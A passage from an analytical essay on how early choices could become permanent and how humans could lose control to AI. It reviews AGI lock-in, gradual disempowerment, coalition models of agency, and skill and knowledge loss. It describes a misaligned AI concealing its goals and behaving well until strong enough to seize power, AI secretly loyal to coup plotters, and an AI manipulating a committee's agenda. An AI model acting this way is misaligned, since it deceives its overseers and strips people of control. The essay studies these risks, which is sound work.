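Hanson accepts most of this and would still let competition continue. He expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will knowingly value having more descendants above all else. He calls this prediction disturbing, but the only way he sees to avoid that outcome is to stop evolution, which would require a strong government over the whole of civilization and would work only until that civilization met aliens. He thinks such a civilization would risk slowly decaying while it held on to its old values, and that stopping evolution is not worth it.

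An unchosen future might also be better than it sounds. Carlsmith points out that locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with such intelligence. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk, considers how human values might survive among many competing AIs. A reader commenting on another version of the transcript, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, doubts that competition would favour things like love, friendship and play, partly because an AGI that gets more chips can run more copies of itself.

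None of this refutes Assadi, who leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good. But Hanson's position raises a question about the definition. Although nobody can stop competition now, if people could and knowingly let it continue, they would have chosen the result, at least in the sense that a gambler chooses to bet.

Assadi is also cautious about remedies. A world government could become a global tyranny, and it might be unusually stable because it would have no foreign rivals. He thinks coordination between countries may be more promising. But he suspects that efforts to prevent an evolutionary future would achieve little, because if competition usually overrides people's decisions, it will probably override a decision to restrain it. Carlsmith favours some limits on competition but also finds them frightening, since they could mean restricting reproduction, technology or the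 kinds of mind that anyone may create.

With the illustrative numbers, an effort that cut the chance of coordination failing from 0.6 to 0.5 would lower the product from 0.21 to 0.175, or by 3.5 percentage points. If an evolutionary future would be about as bad as a permanent tyranny, the effort is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of tyranny by less than 3.5 points.

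## The argument that AI could make early choices permanent

A world government could hold back competition only while it lasted, and states tend not to last. But *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman) argues that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. The goal might be to enforce a constitution, ban a weapon or honour a religion.

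They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and the argument assumes a good deal:

- AGI exists.
- Its builders have had enough time and money to make it pursue the goals they intend, which researchers call solving alignment.
- One institution has, at least for a while, no serious military or economic rival.

### Storing values without loss

A permanent institution needs a record of its founders' values that it can use to settle cases they never imagined. Written records are too limited for this, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of embryo research. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead, which could be emulations of the founders or AI systems that had questioned them at length about difficult cases.

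The record also has to survive. Error-correcting codes add extra digits to stored data so that a computer can detect and repair small faults. Against fires and earthquakes, the institution can keep copies in different places. Suppose it keeps ten, each with a 1% chance of destruction per year, and replaces any lost copy at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is

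0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

Even over a trillion years, the total risk would be about one in a hundred million. But without the yearly replacement, the chance of losing all ten copies within a thousand years would be over 99.9%.

The result also depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose that once in a million years, on average, a war or a computer virus destroys every copy at once. The yearly chance of total loss rises from 10⁻²⁰ to about 10⁻⁶, and the institution has a 63% chance of losing everything within a million years. An eleventh copy would help only if the disaster could not reach it. Finnveden and colleagues accept this and therefore treat global catastrophes and deliberate attacks as separate problems.

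### Building AI that acts on the stored values

A perfectly preserved constitution has no effect if nobody obeys it. Human officials have ambitions of their own, and many governments have fallen because their soldiers rebelled or let others rebel. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving all the essential work to AGI systems that share the institution's goals.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to build such systems reliably. Proponents of the argument agree that alignment may be very difficult, but argue that lock-in needs only a fairly simple version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. The AI's values would only have to be close to the founders'. And a dominant institution could ban competing systems, so it could use slow and expensive methods to check its own.

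The last point is weaker than the others. A country would probably become dominant by building AI faster than its rivals, and it would then have to trust its AI before checking it thoroughly. If that trust were mistaken, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI systems would end up ruling the world. Failure at this step could therefore lock in goals that no human chose, and it would not return the future to ordinary human politics.

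### Preventing value drift

An AI that starts out with the right goals may not keep them. It has to learn about a changing world, and if its values are a mixture of habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, learning could alter them. This unplanned change is called value drift. Error correction cannot prevent it, because the computer is working correctly.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson points out that software does not die but still changes and decays. Firms, cities and nations also outlive their members, and their values often change greatly. These examples show that immortality alone does not keep values stable. But software changes largely because people revise it or the systems around it change, and an untouched copy stays the same.

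Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that would rely on such copies. When a hard question came up, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original AI, give each a different account of the facts, and let them compare conclusions. It would often reset the systems that do routine work to a tested state. If a system had to learn a lot, copies that had learned less would supervise it.

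They also suggest majority votes to remove random drift. Suppose five AI judges each decide wrongly 10% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least three of them are wrong is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%. With 101 judges it would be about 10⁻²⁴.

But copies of the same AI will probably make many of the same mistakes. Suppose that some misleading argument fools all five judges in 5% of cases, and that their other errors are independent and bring each judge's overall error rate to 10%. The majority is then wrong about 5.1% of the time, and adding more judges cannot bring this below 5%. If the judges always erred together, five would be no better than one. Showing them different evidence should make their errors less alike, but it cannot remove a flaw that the original AI had.

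As a last resort, the institution could refuse to consider whatever unsettles its judges. It could ban some kinds of philosophy, or halt technological and social change so that no new questions arise. This might well work, but an institution that stopped technology too early could never leave Earth. Constantly resetting AI systems could also be a moral catastrophe if they can suffer, though that would not deter an unscrupulous ruler.

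### Preventing disruption from nature or rivals

Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten civilization mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI systems running on nuclear power could keep running until the dust settled. Plants and animals will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes. To outlast the Earth, an institution would have to spread to other solar systems.

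Human rivals would be easier to deal with, since loyal AI systems could vastly outnumber them. The institution could assign an AI to watch each person, though it would probably only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into unclaimed parts of space. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips, which together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person constantly would cost $87,600 a year, several times the average person's income. Universal surveillance would therefore be affordable only if computing became much cheaper or the world much richer, and Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to cause both.

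Their main uncertainty here is cybersecurity. A world run from one centre might be vulnerable to a single attack that damaged everything at once, and spare copies would not help if they all had the same weakness. Alien civilizations could also be strong enough to interfere, but the institution would probably not meet any for billions of years.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, and those about alignment and drift less certain. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since a completely stagnant one could last that long. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

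### Other ways for early choices to last

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that early events could shape the far future in several other ways. Path-dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. He prefers this term to "lock-in" because "lock-in" suggests that nobody can escape, when often the people in power could change course but never will.

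One mechanism is immortality. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the police, the army and the Politburo with copies of himself. But immortality alone might not extend a dictator's rule by much. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Dictators mostly lose power in other ways, so a ruler who wanted to stay in power for ever would need protection from those too.

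Values could also outlive the people who hold them. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may become able to choose their children's. A dictator who could design citizens to like him would not have to spy on them. Habermas worried about how design would affect one child's freedom, but design on this scale would affect everyone who might have changed society. A democracy could also end moral progress by designing every child to hold the accepted views, if that progress depends on young people seeing things afresh.

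Adults might do something similar to themselves. With enough control over their own brains or code, believers could make their faith immune to evidence, and others might feel pressure to prove their loyalty in the same way. A person who chose to obey a teacher, and also to go on wanting to obey, would probably never reverse the choice.

MacAskill also expects change to slow if power is concentrated in a few hands, because a ruler with no rivals doesn't have to listen to critics. A global dictator could still step down or think carefully about ethics, but MacAskill suspects that people who win such power are unusually likely to be sadists or psychopaths.

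Space settlement could preserve an early division of power among many groups. MacAskill thinks star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack. An attacker light-years away would have out-of-date information about where anything was, and a cloud of dust could wreck ships travelling near the speed of light. If systems went to whoever arrived first, or to the highest bidder, the groups that were strongest or richest at the time might own most of the galaxy indefinitely. Carlsmith's doubts about defence in space apply here too. MacAskill also grants that fixed borders would not stop ideas from spreading.

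### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. If V is the value of the future and H is everything that happens before 2100, his claim is roughly that

E[Var(V given H)] ≈ ⅔ Var(V)

So someone who knew how the century had gone would still, on average, face about two thirds of today's uncertainty. This would be true if the century had a one-in-three chance of settling everything and otherwise settled nothing, or if many events each settled a little. MacAskill attributes most of the reduction in uncertainty to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans.

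He gives reasons for the estimate but no calculation. When he wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks AGI will more likely than not cause explosive growth in technology and industry. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives odds of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, will begin within ten years. He expects the explosion to leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest, and the leader to have strong reasons to protect its position. He thinks some people in power will use the new technology to keep that power, because people in power have so often tried to do so.

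These reasons support the view that a lot could be settled soon, but they don't support the particular figure, since someone could accept all of them and still estimate a tenth or a half. Hanson doubts that any single power would take over, because he thinks this would require an implausibly sudden jump in AI ability. He adds that immortal beings could easily go on competing with one another. A reader of MacAskill's summary similarly objects that natural selection would continue among immortal institutions with conflicting values. MacAskill has to answer that one side wins, that defence beats attack, or that AGI enforces a treaty between them, all of which are possible but don't follow from immortality.

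*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes the claim in MacAskill's earlier book that history shows a pattern of things being easy to change early and hard to change later. The 2025 essay depends less on that pattern. MacAskill grants, for the sake of argument, that almost nothing so far has had permanent effects, and compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops.

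Lower variance is not the same as more human control, since a war could settle the future as firmly as a worldwide vote.

### Seizure of power by a small group

Finnveden and colleagues imagine most of the world's powers agreeing to create the dominant institution, but a few people might create it by force. A coup today needs soldiers, police and officials to take part or at least stand aside, and they can refuse. If AI did their jobs, a coup might no longer need their cooperation.

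In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill cites an analysis by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how AI might enable coups. One danger they identify is AI systems loyal to an individual leader instead of an institution. If the leader kept this loyalty secret, a parliament might believe until the day of the coup that it commanded its army. Afterwards, the techniques that could keep a constitution stable would work just as well to keep a dictator in power.

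The plotters would be taking a large risk, because they would have to trust their AI systems to seize a country and then hand it over, with few other people able to check those systems. If alignment had failed, the plotters would have helped the AI take power from everyone, including themselves.

### Who gains and who loses agency

If early choices become permanent, the people who make them gain long-run agency at the expense of everyone who comes later. Suppose they fix a constitution for a million years, with ten billion people alive at any time, each living a hundred years. The constitution would govern 100 trillion people, about 12,000 for every person alive today, and almost none of them would have had any say in it.

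How much agency later generations lose depends on what becomes permanent. A permanent ban on a weapon that could end civilization leaves nearly every other question open, and may give them more agency by keeping them alive. Permanent rule by one doctrine leaves them almost no agency. Permanent elections fall in between, because voting gives people little power if earlier rulers designed the voters.

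MacAskill calls a related problem the lock-in paradox: some institutions may have to be permanent to prevent a more complete lock-in of bad values. He has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend centuries working out what is good before doing anything irreversible. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to protect this reflection and limit competition might itself become the permanent ruler. MacAskill's later proposals include making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, which partly addresses this danger, but an expiry date only helps if somebody can make the rulers respect it.

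### Whether people would choose permanence

Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they could never change. But they point out that some authoritarian leaders have wanted lasting influence, and that people with milder views might want some rules to be permanent, such as protections for individual freedom.

Another argument is that society will almost certainly enter a stable state eventually if the yearly chance of entering one never falls below some fixed level above zero. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. But people who saw the danger might keep reducing the yearly chance, which weakens the argument.

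People could also make a choice permanent in stages, rather than all at once. MacAskill describes a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough. If each stage has a 10% chance of failure, the government has about a 17% chance of completing the 17 stages it needs to last more than a million years, and no chance of lasting for ever. If the chance of failure halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

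In general, if h(t) is the rate at which the government risks losing power at time t, the chance that it survives until time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

This probability stays above zero forever only if the total risk, added up over all future time, is finite. A constant risk each time the elapsed time doubles corresponds to a rate that falls in proportion to 1/t, which is slightly too slow to keep the total finite.

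MacAskill thinks refusing to lock in one's values may seem reckless, since a liberal society that leaves the future open could one day become fascist. He points out that a fascist could use the same argument against liberals. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued against locking in today's best guesses forever, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet.

Moral convergence would limit how many different values could become permanent. If every institution that keeps studying ethics eventually reaches the same view, its founders can preserve a different one only by stopping that study. Finnveden and colleagues accept this and say their claim would then apply only to institutions that refuse to investigate some philosophical questions. They hope that few would refuse. Nobody knows whether such convergence would happen, and MacAskill suspects that people's final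 beliefs may depend heavily on where they start. Even if continued study would lead to convergence, the first people to hold permanent power could still decide whether to allow it.

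## Arguments and formal models of how humans could lose their part in decisions

A permanent constitution or dictatorship needs founders who want it to last, but humans could lose control of the future to AI without anyone wanting that. An AI system with its own goals might seize control quickly, which writers on AI risk call a sudden takeover. People might also hand over one decision after another until they had none left to make, which these writers call gradual disempowerment.

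### Sudden takeover

The argument that an AI system could take over suddenly starts from the difficulty of giving it exactly the goals its makers intend. A very capable system might end up with somewhat different goals. Whatever they are, it will probably achieve more of them if nobody switches it off or retrains it, and if it controls more money, computers and factories. So it has a reason to take power from humans. It also has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to succeed, because people would shut it down if it tried too early. Its makers could therefore test it for years without finding anything wrong, then lose control within days. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) names Bostrom, Ord and Carlsmith among the writers who have described rapid seizures of control.

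*Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes several reasons to doubt that risk. One is that engineers improve AI step by step and can add safety controls as they go. Others are that an AI trying to improve itself would meet increasing friction, and that the limits of physical infrastructure would slow a takeover. The first argument is weak against a system that hides its goals, because engineers can only fix faults they notice. The other two are stronger, but they concern how fast AI could gain power, and gradual disempowerment could happen slowly and without a hostile AI.

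### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. In outline:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
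3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose the influence they had without trying, and their deliberate influence weakens too.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. So humans could lose influence over all of them and have no way to get it back.

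The argument depends most on the claim that people have influence without trying. A ruler who cares nothing for his subjects still needs soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their cousins. A greedy employer still has to pay enough to attract workers. People have never lived in a society that could do without them, so it is hard to tell how much of their good treatment comes from being needed.

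A state's care for its people can't depend entirely on needing their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich countries spend a large share of their budgets on them. Pensioners vote, and most workers have parents and hope to grow old themselves. So a state can look after people it doesn't need, but those people may have to rely on the support of others whose work it does need. If AI did all the work, there would be no workers left to give that support.

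*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Kulveit and colleagues' model but disputes its starting conditions. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects to another assumption, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If AI stalled at a level where every hospital and ministry still needed human supervisors, those supervisors would keep their bargaining power. The more likely a stall is, the less likely the model's conclusion becomes, but the objection doesn't show what would protect people if progress continued.

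For people to lose their part in the economy, AI would have to replace them and not just help them. Economists sometimes reply, correctly, that people can find work even alongside machines that do everything better, as long as the machines are scarce and have more valuable things to do. But that work may not pay enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

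Until recently, culture depended on people to write every song and sermon and pass it on, so ideas that quickly ruined whoever held them usually did not spread far. AI systems can produce and spread ideas without being harmed by them. People would still choose what to watch and believe, which limits what can spread for as long as human attention earns money. But companies already profit from material that is hard to stop watching, whether or not it does the viewer any good, and AI could make more of it at less cost.

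Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses may feed one another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and culture shapes how people vote and spend. How far the losses go depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence in the economy, and each point lost in one system costs them a further r points in each of the other two. The total loss is then

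10 / (1 − 2r)

If r is 0.2, the total loss is about 17 points across the three systems, which is bad but limited. If r is 0.4, the total is 50 points. If r is 0.5 or more, the losses keep growing until people have no influence left. Feedback therefore leads to total disempowerment only if it is strong enough, and nobody has measured how strong it is.

Losing influence in the economy could even increase people's influence over the state, because those who lose their jobs may vote in large numbers for a government that restricts AI. Kulveit and colleagues are right about irreversibility only if this kind of backlash is too weak or comes too late. It might well come too late if each small change seems harmless, but some changes, such as mass unemployment, would be hard to miss.

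### Owners, voters and AI advisers

Perhaps humans could keep control without working, as owners already do. If AI did every job, nearly all income would go to whoever owned the machines, and a law could require those owners to be human.

But many people own almost nothing, so this might leave most of humanity without influence even if some humans kept a great deal. The owners' share of wealth could also shrink slowly. Suppose that human-owned firms and AI-run firms with no human owners each hold half the world's wealth, and that all earn 10% a year. If the human owners spend 3% of their wealth each year and the other firms reinvest everything, the human share falls from 50% to about 6% in a century. A ban on firms without human owners would prevent this, but only while somebody enforced it. Owners rely on the state to protect their property, so they are safe only if humans keep control of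 the state.

Citizens can vote whether or not they work. A parliament could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, and citizens could vote out any government that cut that income. But a government might ignore the election result, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective.

Norway is some evidence that voters can keep control of a state that needs less from them. It had democratic institutions before it found oil, and its government still answers to voters although oil pays for much of its spending. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, police and ministries, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed nobody.

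Human soldiers have often obeyed unlawful orders, so AI soldiers built to refuse such orders could in principle protect voters better. This seems to me the best answer to the worry about voters, but a country would have to adopt it before any leader was strong enough to insist on personal loyalty, and would need a way to check that the makers had built the soldiers as promised.

The remaining hope is that everyone will have an aligned AI adviser that is honest, has more expertise in law, economics and politics than any human, and pursues only its user's goals. A farmer could ask whether a new law would take away her grandchildren's influence, and get a good answer. Millions of people with such advisers might notice gradual disempowerment early and agree on how to stop it.

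But an adviser can only help people use the power they have, such as money, votes or something the other side wants. So advisers would help most while people still had something to bargain with. The advice could also change what people want, which is the risk that Mitelut and colleagues describe. Someone who always follows her adviser has control only if she could tell when to stop.

### Counting decisive coalitions

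Arguments about influence are hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a measure in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organization RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It is minimal if losing any one member would leave the rest unable to settle it.

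They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them. A committee of five that decides by majority makes a simple example. Any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If h of the five are human, the number of all-human ones is h(h − 1)(h − 2)/6. Replacing the humans one at a time with AI members gives these counts:

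| Humans | AIs | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Humans lose six of their ten three-member coalitions when the first AI replaces one of them, even though they still have four fifths of the votes. With three humans and two AIs, the humans can win without AI support only if all three agree. After one more replacement, the three AIs can win without any human support, and the two humans need at least one AI to win. Counting seats would show the same loss of one seat at each step.

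The counts show who could win, but they can understate the AIs' influence because they don't reflect who votes together. Suppose the two AIs on a committee with three humans are copies of the same model and always agree, while each human is equally likely to vote either way. The AIs then get their way unless all three humans oppose them, which is 87.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for each human. The table can also overstate the loss of human influence, because it counts an AI member's vote as the AI's own even when the AI simply votes as an absent human has told it to.

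Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. One is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power, as in the table. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer humans take part. If two members of an all-human committee of five leave and nobody replaces them, the minimal coalitions shrink from three people to two. Their composition is still entirely human, but their size shows that fewer people are now enough to decide.

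The remaining one is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that reach voters. Suppose a committee of five humans must choose between a bridge, a tunnel and a ferry. Two members rank them in that order, two prefer the tunnel, then the ferry, then the bridge, and one prefers the ferry, then the bridge, then the tunnel. In head-to-head votes, the bridge beats the tunnel by 3 to 2, the tunnel beats the ferry by 4 to 1, and the ferry beats the bridge by 3 to 2. If an AI secretary decides which two options the committee votes on first, with the winner facing the third, it can secure any of the three results. To get the bridge, it has the committee choose between the tunnel and the ferry first.

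All ten minimal coalitions in this committee are human, and the AI has no vote. Leaving an option out is even easier than arranging the order. All five members might prefer to repair an old bridge, but they can't vote for that option if they have never heard of it. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the mechanisms because it would be practically invisible.

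Someone who knew about the AI secretary could count it as a member. Adopting the repair then requires the AI and any three humans, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of which include the AI. The number of all-human coalitions that can adopt the repair is therefore zero, not ten. The mathematics can account for agenda control, but only if the person counting coalitions knows where the options come from.

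The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee of three humans and two AIs would reach it if the rules changed so that the two AIs could settle everything by agreeing and nobody could settle anything without them.

We cannot tell from this condition alone whether humans have lost their say in decisions. A human dictator meets it, as a single minimal coalition of one, and so does a jury of twelve people who must all agree, as a single minimal coalition of twelve. The committee of five AIs in the last row of the table has ten minimal coalitions, so it has not reached the end state, yet no human has any say in it. The end state measures how concentrated power is, so it is a poor warning of human disempowerment unless someone also checks who belongs to the coalition.

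The count also does not show why the loss would be permanent. Boudreaux gives reasons from outside the mathematics: the AIs in control might not choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These reasons are plausible, but how far each one holds depends on the institution. A hospital that still trained its doctors to work without AI could go back more easily than one that had stopped.

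Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military decisions and critical infrastructure. They also want organizations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. A rule that kept at least three humans on the committee would preserve one all-human coalition, but would do nothing about the secretary. Boudreaux suggests watching how often humans override AI recommendations. A falling rate could mean that people have stopped checking or that the recommendations have improved. Giving people a few deliberately bad recommendations would help distinguish the two.

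### How one worker can lose a skill

Coalition counts assume that people can judge their options. Several economic models address whether people would keep that ability if AI did more of their thinking. The results follow from the models' assumptions and are not forecasts.

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a single worker. Let S be the worker's skill, which is also what she produces without AI, and let u be the share of the work done with AI, from 0 to 1. Her output is

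p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here α is the value AI adds regardless of who uses it, and β is how much its value depends on the user's skill. The γ term means each additional task is less worth delegating, because people delegate the easiest ones first. Both α and β depend on the tool and how people use it. A language model that fills in standard reports has a high α and a low β. The same model might have a low α and a high β when a consultant uses it to plan strategy, since it helps only someone who knows what to ask.

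Skill grows with practice and fades without it:

dS/dt = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

S̄ is the worker's potential skill, and κ is the speed at which she learns and forgets. If u stays constant, her skill settles at S̄(1 − u), so someone who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill.

In Caosun and Aral's model, a decision-maker chooses how much AI to use so as to maximize total output over time, discounting later output at a rate δ. They show that even a fully informed decision-maker may choose a path that ends with lower output than before.

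With one of the paper's sets of values (S̄ = 1, β = 1, γ = 1, κ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1) and α = 1, the best choice is to use AI for 12.5% of the work. Output jumps from 1 to about 1.11. As skill fades towards 0.875, output drops below its original level after about seven years (if κ and δ are yearly rates) and ends near 0.98. The choice is still rational at a 10% discount rate, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. If the other values stay the same, this pattern holds for any α between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range nobody adopts AI, and above it long-run output is higher than it was without AI.

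If a manager decides how a worker uses AI, the worker may end up worse off. Suppose the manager discounts the future at 10% a year, but the worker has a long career ahead and discounts it at 2%. Measured at her own rate, she would have done better over her career without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. It can also arise when a skill benefits the worker in ways the manager ignores, such as by helping her find another job.

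A higher α removes the loss of output but not the loss of skill. If α is 3, the best choice is to use AI for everything, which doubles output and reduces skill to zero. This is a great success by the model's standard, but the worker could no longer tell whether the AI was doing the job well. It is probably the worst case in the model for human agency, so the size of the economic gain is a poor measure of how much control people keep.

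Caosun and Aral also find that workers' skills can diverge when output depends less on their expertise. AI then helps experts less, so they keep practising and reach their full potential, while beginners rely on it and end up with no skill. A profession in which this happened might show no obvious problem until its experts retired.

All these results assume that working with AI provides no practice. If it instead provides λ times as much practice as unaided work, skill settles at S̄(1 − (1 − λ)u). Someone who uses AI for half her work would keep half her potential skill if λ is 0, and 90% of it if λ is 0.8. A good AI tutor might raise λ above 1, making her more skilled than if she had worked alone. So the model leaves open whether AI makes people less capable in general. That depends largely on λ, which experiments can estimate for particular tools and tasks.

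### How a community can lose its knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), models a loss of knowledge that harms everyone, whereas losing a skill mostly harms the person who loses it. The paper distinguishes general knowledge, such as how bonds and shares work, from knowledge of one's own situation, such as how soon one will need the money. A good decision requires both, and each makes the other more useful.

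People who study to make better decisions for themselves usually also add a little to what their community knows. Someone who studies finance to invest her savings, for example, can answer a friend's questions. She gets hardly any of the benefit of that contribution, so she doesn't consider it when she decides how much to study. AI that gives good advice about her own situation removes much of her reason to study. She makes better decisions with less effort, but the community loses her contribution.

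A much simpler model than theirs shows how this can tip a community into collapse. Let K be the community's stock of general knowledge, and suppose a tenth of it goes out of date each year. If people study, they add 10 units a year, so the stock settles at 100. If they stop, it shrinks towards zero. Studying costs each person 20 and brings a benefit of K(1 − a), where a is the accuracy of the AI's advice, from 0 to 1. People therefore study only if

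K > 20 / (1 − a)

Without AI, people keep studying as long as K is above 20. If a is 0.5, the threshold rises to 40, and if a is 0.75, it rises to 80. A community with K at 100 would be safe in either case, but with the more accurate AI, a few years of bad schooling that cut K to 75 would start a collapse. Once a reaches 0.8, even a K of 100 doesn't give people enough reason to study, so knowledge collapses whatever its starting level.

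Acemoglu and colleagues find the same pattern in a more realistic model, for fields where people cut their effort sharply when it benefits them less. In the collapsed state, people still get high-quality personal advice but have no general knowledge to combine it with. More accurate AI leaves people better off up to a point, beyond which the harm to shared knowledge outweighs the benefit.

In the model, by contrast, helping people pool what they have learned always makes them better off and makes collapse less likely. A search engine that finds other people's explanations is therefore a different kind of technology from an assistant that tells each user what to do.

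Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could prevent collapse by deliberately making personal advice less accurate. This works in the model, but it would be hard to defend to a patient given worse medical advice for the sake of future knowledge, and people would have a strong incentive to use an unrestricted system from abroad. Paying people to produce general knowledge looks more practical. Governments already do this for scientists, partly because science benefits people who did not pay for it. The people in the model are also short-lived, so they have no reason to study to improve their own later decisions, whereas a real 20-year-old might.

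The two models differ on how easily people could recover. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who stops using AI regains her skill at the same rate as she lost it, so with κ at 0.3 she regains half of the lost skill in a little over two years. In the simple model of shared knowledge, turning off the AI leads to recovery only while K is above 20. A stock of 100 falls to that level about 15 years after people stop studying, and after that they have too little general knowledge for studying to be worthwhile. If real communities resemble this model, a country that wanted the option of doing without AI would have to keep some people learning all along.

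Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that produces new general knowledge without human help. Their main results still hold as long as the AI's knowledge is not a perfect substitute for human learning, although total knowledge then falls to some level above zero instead of disappearing. AGI might be a perfect substitute, since it could do the research as well as people can. In that case knowledge would not collapse, but people would have no more reason to learn than before, and they might be unable to check the advice they relied on.

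## What history shows about lasting and deliberate influence

History provides evidence of how much influence people have had in practice, which models of how they might lose it can't. It bears on whether early events keep shaping societies for centuries, and on whether people have ever deliberately held back a technology. These questions are separate because even an accident can have effects that last for centuries, and a careful plan may leave no trace after a generation.

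### The slave trades and the plough

Economists who study persistence look for events in the distant past that predict how people live now. Nunn (2008), in *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, asked whether the trades that took about 18 million people out of Africa between 1400 and 1900 help to explain which African countries are poor today. He used shipping records to count the people who left each part of the coast, but raiders had captured many of them inland. He traced their origins through sale records, court papers and registers that listed their ethnicity. For example, if 100,000 people left one country's ports, and the documents listed four people from that country for every one from its inland neighbour, he assigned 80,000 to the coastal country and 20,000 to the neighbour.

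Across 52 countries, those that lost more people to the slave trade for their size had lower incomes in 2000. Log slave exports one standard deviation higher were associated with log income 0.36 to 0.62 standard deviations lower. If the relationship is causal, one of Nunn's estimates implies that a country with the average income of $1,249 would have had about $1,864 with log slave exports one standard deviation lower.

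Nunn finds that the regions that lost the most people to the slave trades tended to be those with the densest populations in 1400, a rough sign that they had been prosperous rather than already poor. Portuguese traders found no society north of the Zaire river that could support regular trade, and first established it with the Kongo kingdom, which had a central government and its own currency. Nunn also estimated the effect on income using each country's distance from the places that bought slaves, which affected how many people it lost but presumably didn't affect its income in any other way. The result was similar. His explanation is that raiding and kidnapping turned neighbours against one another and broke up states. In 1526 the king of Kongo complained to Portugal that kidnappers were taking even members of his own family.

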